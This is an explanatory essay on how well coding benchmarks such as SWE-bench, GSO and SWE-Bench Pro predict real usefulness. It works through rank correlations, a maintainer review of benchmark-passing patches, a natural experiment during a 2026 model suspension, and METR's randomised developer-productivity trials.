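Researchers have little access to private code beyond small licensed collections like Real-SWE, and nobody can sample future code. Future projects may also have different standards, as maintainers adapt to agents that write and review more of the code.

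Natural code is closer than self-contained benchmark programs to the work done inside software projects, because it has the dependencies and conventions that benchmark programs lack. Benchmark programs are closer to standalone tasks, such as writing a librarian's formula or an analyst's script.

### Measuring transfer

The third premise is about prediction, and researchers can test it in two ways. They can compare how two benchmarks rank the same models, or they can check whether a benchmark score predicts something outside any benchmark, such as how long programmers take to finish a task or whether a maintainer accepts the code. Comparing benchmarks requires far fewer resources, but it shows only whether the two agree, and both could predict practical usefulness poorly.

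The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation:

$$
\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}
$$

Here n is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of model i. The result is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A value near 0 means that one ranking does not help predict the other.

In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) report the ranks of eight systems on two benchmarks, GSO and SWE-fficiency. In both, a coding agent has to make a real project run faster without breaking it. The systems use the same agent software with different models.

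| Model | Rank on GSO | Rank on SWE-fficiency | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 46, so

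$$
\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 46}{8 \times 63} \approx 0.45
$$

The two benchmarks agree only moderately, even though they use nearly the same kind of task on natural code. They rank about a third of the pairs among the eight systems in opposite order (9 of 28).

With so few systems, one can change the result a lot. GPT-5 accounts for 25 of the 46 points. The correlation across the other seven systems is 0.79.

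Some of the disagreement comes from the scoring rules. GSO counts a task as solved if the agent's version is correct and at least as fast as the programmers' own improvement. SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speed-up by the programmers' speed-up and takes the harmonic mean of these ratios, which gives very low values a large influence. The lowest ratio it allows is 0.001. Suppose an agent exactly matches the programmers on 497 of the 498 tasks and gets the lowest ratio on the last one. GSO's rule would give it 99.8%, but SWE-fficiency's rule gives

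$$
\frac{498}{497 \times 1 + 1/0.001} \approx 0.33
$$

The correlation rose from 0.45 to 0.76 when Chen, Sun and colleagues applied GSO's rule to both sets of results, and fell to 0.24 when they applied SWE-fficiency's rule to both. The choice of rule can therefore matter as much as the choice of code.

An unreliable benchmark also predicts usefulness poorly, even if its code is natural. The same team reran the programmers' own improvements on four types of machine. In a third benchmark, SWE-Perf, only 11 of 140 improvements still met the benchmark's standard for a real improvement every time, because the typical speed-up was close to zero.

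### Different skills within natural code

Agreement is also limited when two repository benchmarks test different tasks. *XREPOTEST* (Le Quang, Cao Van and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write unit tests for 3,642 functions from projects in Rust, Go, Julia, PHP and Ruby. Across 12 of the models, the share of functions for which all the generated tests passed had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the models' scores on SWE-bench Verified.

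The correlation of 0.59 is moderate, though the paper's main text calls it strong. With 12 models, it is also very uncertain (a rough 95% interval is about 0 to 0.87). The correlation was lower, at 0.38, for the share of the function's lines that the tests ran.

The correlation with SWE-bench scores was −0.39 for the share of tests that directly call the function they are supposed to check. For example, a test meant for `days_overdue` might call only `count_open_days` and still pass. Le Quang and colleagues suggest that models with better SWE-bench scores may write more elaborate tests that miss the direct call, but they offer this only as a possibility because they had so few models.

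DevBench allows a similar comparison within one benchmark. Its API category tests whether a model can use a specialised library correctly, as in `fetch_title`. Another category tests whether it can work out the purpose of code from its surroundings, as in `days_overdue`, where the model has to find the grace period. The rank correlation between pass rates in these two categories was only 0.16, compared with an average of 0.44 over all pairs of categories. One pair reached 0.74.

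The correlation of 0.16 doesn't necessarily mean the two skills are almost unrelated. Kumarappan and colleagues calculated it from 54 results, one for each of nine models in each of six languages. If the library tasks were harder in Java and the purpose tasks harder in Python, the correlation would fall even if the same models were best at both.

Still, these results make it unlikely that performance on natural code reflects a single ability. An evaluator who wants a model for writing tests will learn more from how well it writes other tests than from how well it fixes bugs, even though both tasks come from repositories.

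### Puzzle scores and programmers' results

To test whether scores on natural code predict usefulness better than scores on puzzles, a researcher would need a puzzle score, a repository score, and one outcome from practical use for each of several models. The better predictor would be the score that puts the models in an order closer to their order by outcome. The correlations above can't settle this because none of them includes an outcome from practical use.

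Conventional benchmarks seem to have some predictive value. *The RealHumanEval* (2024) reports a study in which 243 people wrote code with help from one of seven models, through either autocomplete or chat. The models had different scores on static benchmarks such as HumanEval. People were more productive with models that scored higher, but the gain in productivity was not proportional to the gain in score, so benchmark scores can indicate which model will help more without showing how much more.

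The same study found that programmers' preferences did not correlate with their performance. This affects how to interpret *Copilot Arena* (2025), a platform that collected more than 11,604 votes on ten models from people using a coding assistant. The ranking from these votes differed from those of static benchmarks, which the paper links to the kinds of task people brought. But if people don't reliably prefer the model that helps them most, a benchmark's ranking can differ from theirs and still correctly reflect which models make them more productive.

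Repository benchmarks currently have one clear advantage over HumanEval, which can't predict differences between leading models because they solve nearly all of it. This advantage comes from difficulty, so a new set of hard puzzles would have it too. The claim that natural code predicts usefulness better because it is natural is plausible but unproven. Testing it would require a study that relates both kinds of score to the same outcome. *The RealHumanEval* relates benchmarks like HumanEval to productivity, and Hua relates SWE-Bench Pro to merged pull requests, but the two studies differ in their models, years and outcomes.

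### Would maintainers accept the code?

Wright assumes that useful code is readable, but the tests in a repository benchmark don't check readability. The reviewers in METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) did. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

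The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. METR divided each model's approval rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches approved would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the patches' approval rate was still about 24 percentage points below their pass rate on the benchmark's tests. Roughly half of the patches that passed would not have been merged. Some had poor style or ignored the project's standards, some broke other code, and some did not fix the problem.

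The study also shows that a higher test score may bring little practical gain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of the 95 tasks, and Claude 4 Opus passed on 60. But the number of patches that the maintainers would merge hardly changed, because much of the gain came from patches that worked but were badly written. Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed on only three more tasks than Claude 4 Opus, and it improved mainly in code quality, which the tests do not measure.

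These results do not show that models cannot write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer, while the human patches had already been through review. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so current models may do better. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks.

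A benchmark can overstate how many patches are usable and still rank models correctly. METR's comparison covers only five models, so it is stronger evidence about the size of the scores than about how the models rank.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

A US export control directive made it possible to test whether a difference in repository scores matters to developers in their own work. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, had to withdraw it three days later because of the directive, and made it available again on 1 July. In the meantime, most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5.

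Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days, and compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The main outcome was the merge rate, the share of pull requests merged within seven days.

Much of the gap between the two models' merge rates came from differences between the people who chose each model. On seven Wednesdays in July and August, 91.7% of requests naming Opus 4.8 were successful, compared with 89.2% of those naming Fable 5, even though Opus 4.8 had the lower benchmark score. When Hua compared only requests from the same developer in the same repository, the gap fell from 2.6 points to 0.9 and was no longer statistically significant.

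The suspension avoids this problem because the developers did not choose when to switch. Hua used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group of interest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Fable 5 users had a merge rate of 93% with the model and 91% without it, while the comparison group had 92% and 91.4% on the same days. The estimated effect of access would be

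$$
(93 - 91) - (92 - 91.4) = 1.4 \text{ points}
$$

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a holiday. It relies on the assumption that the groups would have changed in the same way if there had been no suspension. The full calculation also allows for each developer's usual merge rate:

$$
m_{d,t} = a_d + g_t + b_1 B_{d,t} + b_2 F_{d,t} + b_3 R_{d,t} + e_{d,t}
$$

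Here m is 1 if someone merged a request from developer d on day t within seven days, and 0 if not. The terms a and g stand for the developer and the day, and e is the unexplained remainder. B, F and R mark the Fable 5 users' requests before the release, during the first three days, and after the model returned. The suspension is the baseline, so the effect of access is the average of b₂ and b₃.

Hua also studied developers who switched to a newer Claude model at one of several releases in 2026. The newer models scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. The table shows the estimated changes, with 95% intervals.

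| Outcome | Access to Fable 5 | Moving to a newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Merged within seven days | +1.4 points (−1.4 to +4.3) | −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2) |
| Merged within one hour | 0.0 points (−5.8 to +5.8) | +0.8 points (−2.1 to +3.8) |
| Requests with a failed automatic check | Not estimated | +0.3 points (−1.4 to +2.0) |
| Merged requests per week | Not estimated | +2.4% (−4.9% to +10.2%) |

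None of these changes is statistically significant. However, developers with access to Fable 5 did not always use it. They named it in 82% of their requests in the first three days but only 27% after it returned. Adjusting for this gives an effect of 2.7 points for each request that used Fable 5, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

The sample is also unusual because Hua had to rely on requests whose descriptions name the model, and only about 1% of merged Claude Code requests do. When Hua repeated the analysis on all requests from the same developers, the estimate was +0.5 points (−2.3 to +3.3). Out of many alternative calculations, one showed a significant benefit from Fable 5, of 3.6 points, when it used all requests and gave each developer equal weight.

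### The ceiling on merge rates

The strongest reason for doubting that these results show equal usefulness is that nearly every request succeeded anyway. Before Fable 5 came out, its future users already had a merge rate of 92.7%, which left only 7.3 points for any model to gain. If Fable 5 had rescued 11% of the requests that would otherwise have failed, the rate would have risen by

$$
0.11 \times 7.3 \approx 0.8 \text{ points}
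$$

Hua's data could not have distinguished such a gain from zero. The study of newer models left just as little room for a gain, because developers already had a merge rate of 94.5% in the week before they switched.

A merge also showed little more than that the developer was satisfied. In a sample of 2,019 requests, the developers who opened them merged 95%, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. The median request was open for less than half an hour. If Fable 5 saved a developer an hour of corrections before they opened the request, the merge rate would not reflect it.

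Hua replies that other outcomes had more room to improve. Only about three quarters of requests were merged within an hour, and the number of merged requests per week has no upper limit, but neither measure rose significantly. The merge rate also didn't rise among developers who had at least one unmerged request in the week before switching. These replies weaken the objection but don't remove it, because the interval for weekly requests allows a 10% increase, which many employers would consider valuable, and the other outcomes depend mostly on authors approving their own work.

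When someone else reviews the code, the outcome depends on more than the model's coding ability. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, found that projects integrated agents' pull requests when the agents responded to reviewers and moved towards what the reviewers wanted. SWE-Bench Pro doesn't test this, since the agent never talks to a reviewer.

Hua's explanation is that developers mostly give agents tasks that the older model could already do. The evidence includes a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, more than half of whom said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work. Developers also did not seem to give newer models harder tasks, judging by the length of their descriptions and the share of new features. If so, SWE-Bench Pro may correctly show that Fable 5 can solve harder problems, but the difference doesn't matter until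 developers give it such problems. A few days or weeks may be too short for them to change their habits.

Hua's study is therefore good evidence that an 11-point lead on natural code doesn't necessarily produce a large, immediate rise in merged work, but weak evidence that the better model saves no time or can't do anything new. It also doesn't show that puzzles predict usefulness better. Scores on a saturated puzzle benchmark would have correctly predicted little difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, but only because they differ little between any two leading models.

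### How much faster do developers work?

METR has run two randomised trials that measured time, an outcome without this ceiling. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use. Because the trials compare AI with no AI, they show how useful the tools are overall, not whether a higher-scoring model is more useful than a lower-scoring one.

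In the first trial, between February and June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%). The best models of the time could resolve 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified without help, so a respectable score on natural code did not mean that experts saved time. Judging by the maintainers' reviews, one reason may be that a patch can pass its tests and still need a lot of work.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that, with AI, the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). The change since the first trial is in the direction one would expect from rising benchmark scores, but both intervals include zero.

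By then, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks its estimates of the speedup are probably too low. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models seem to speed developers up materially, but that this type of trial has become unreliable.

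The estimated speed-up depends on which tasks are counted. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of the same data, estimates a speed-up of 6% over the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers made these predictions before they knew whether they could use AI. They probably expected even more help on the tasks they held back from the experiment, so the benefit there may be larger than 12%.
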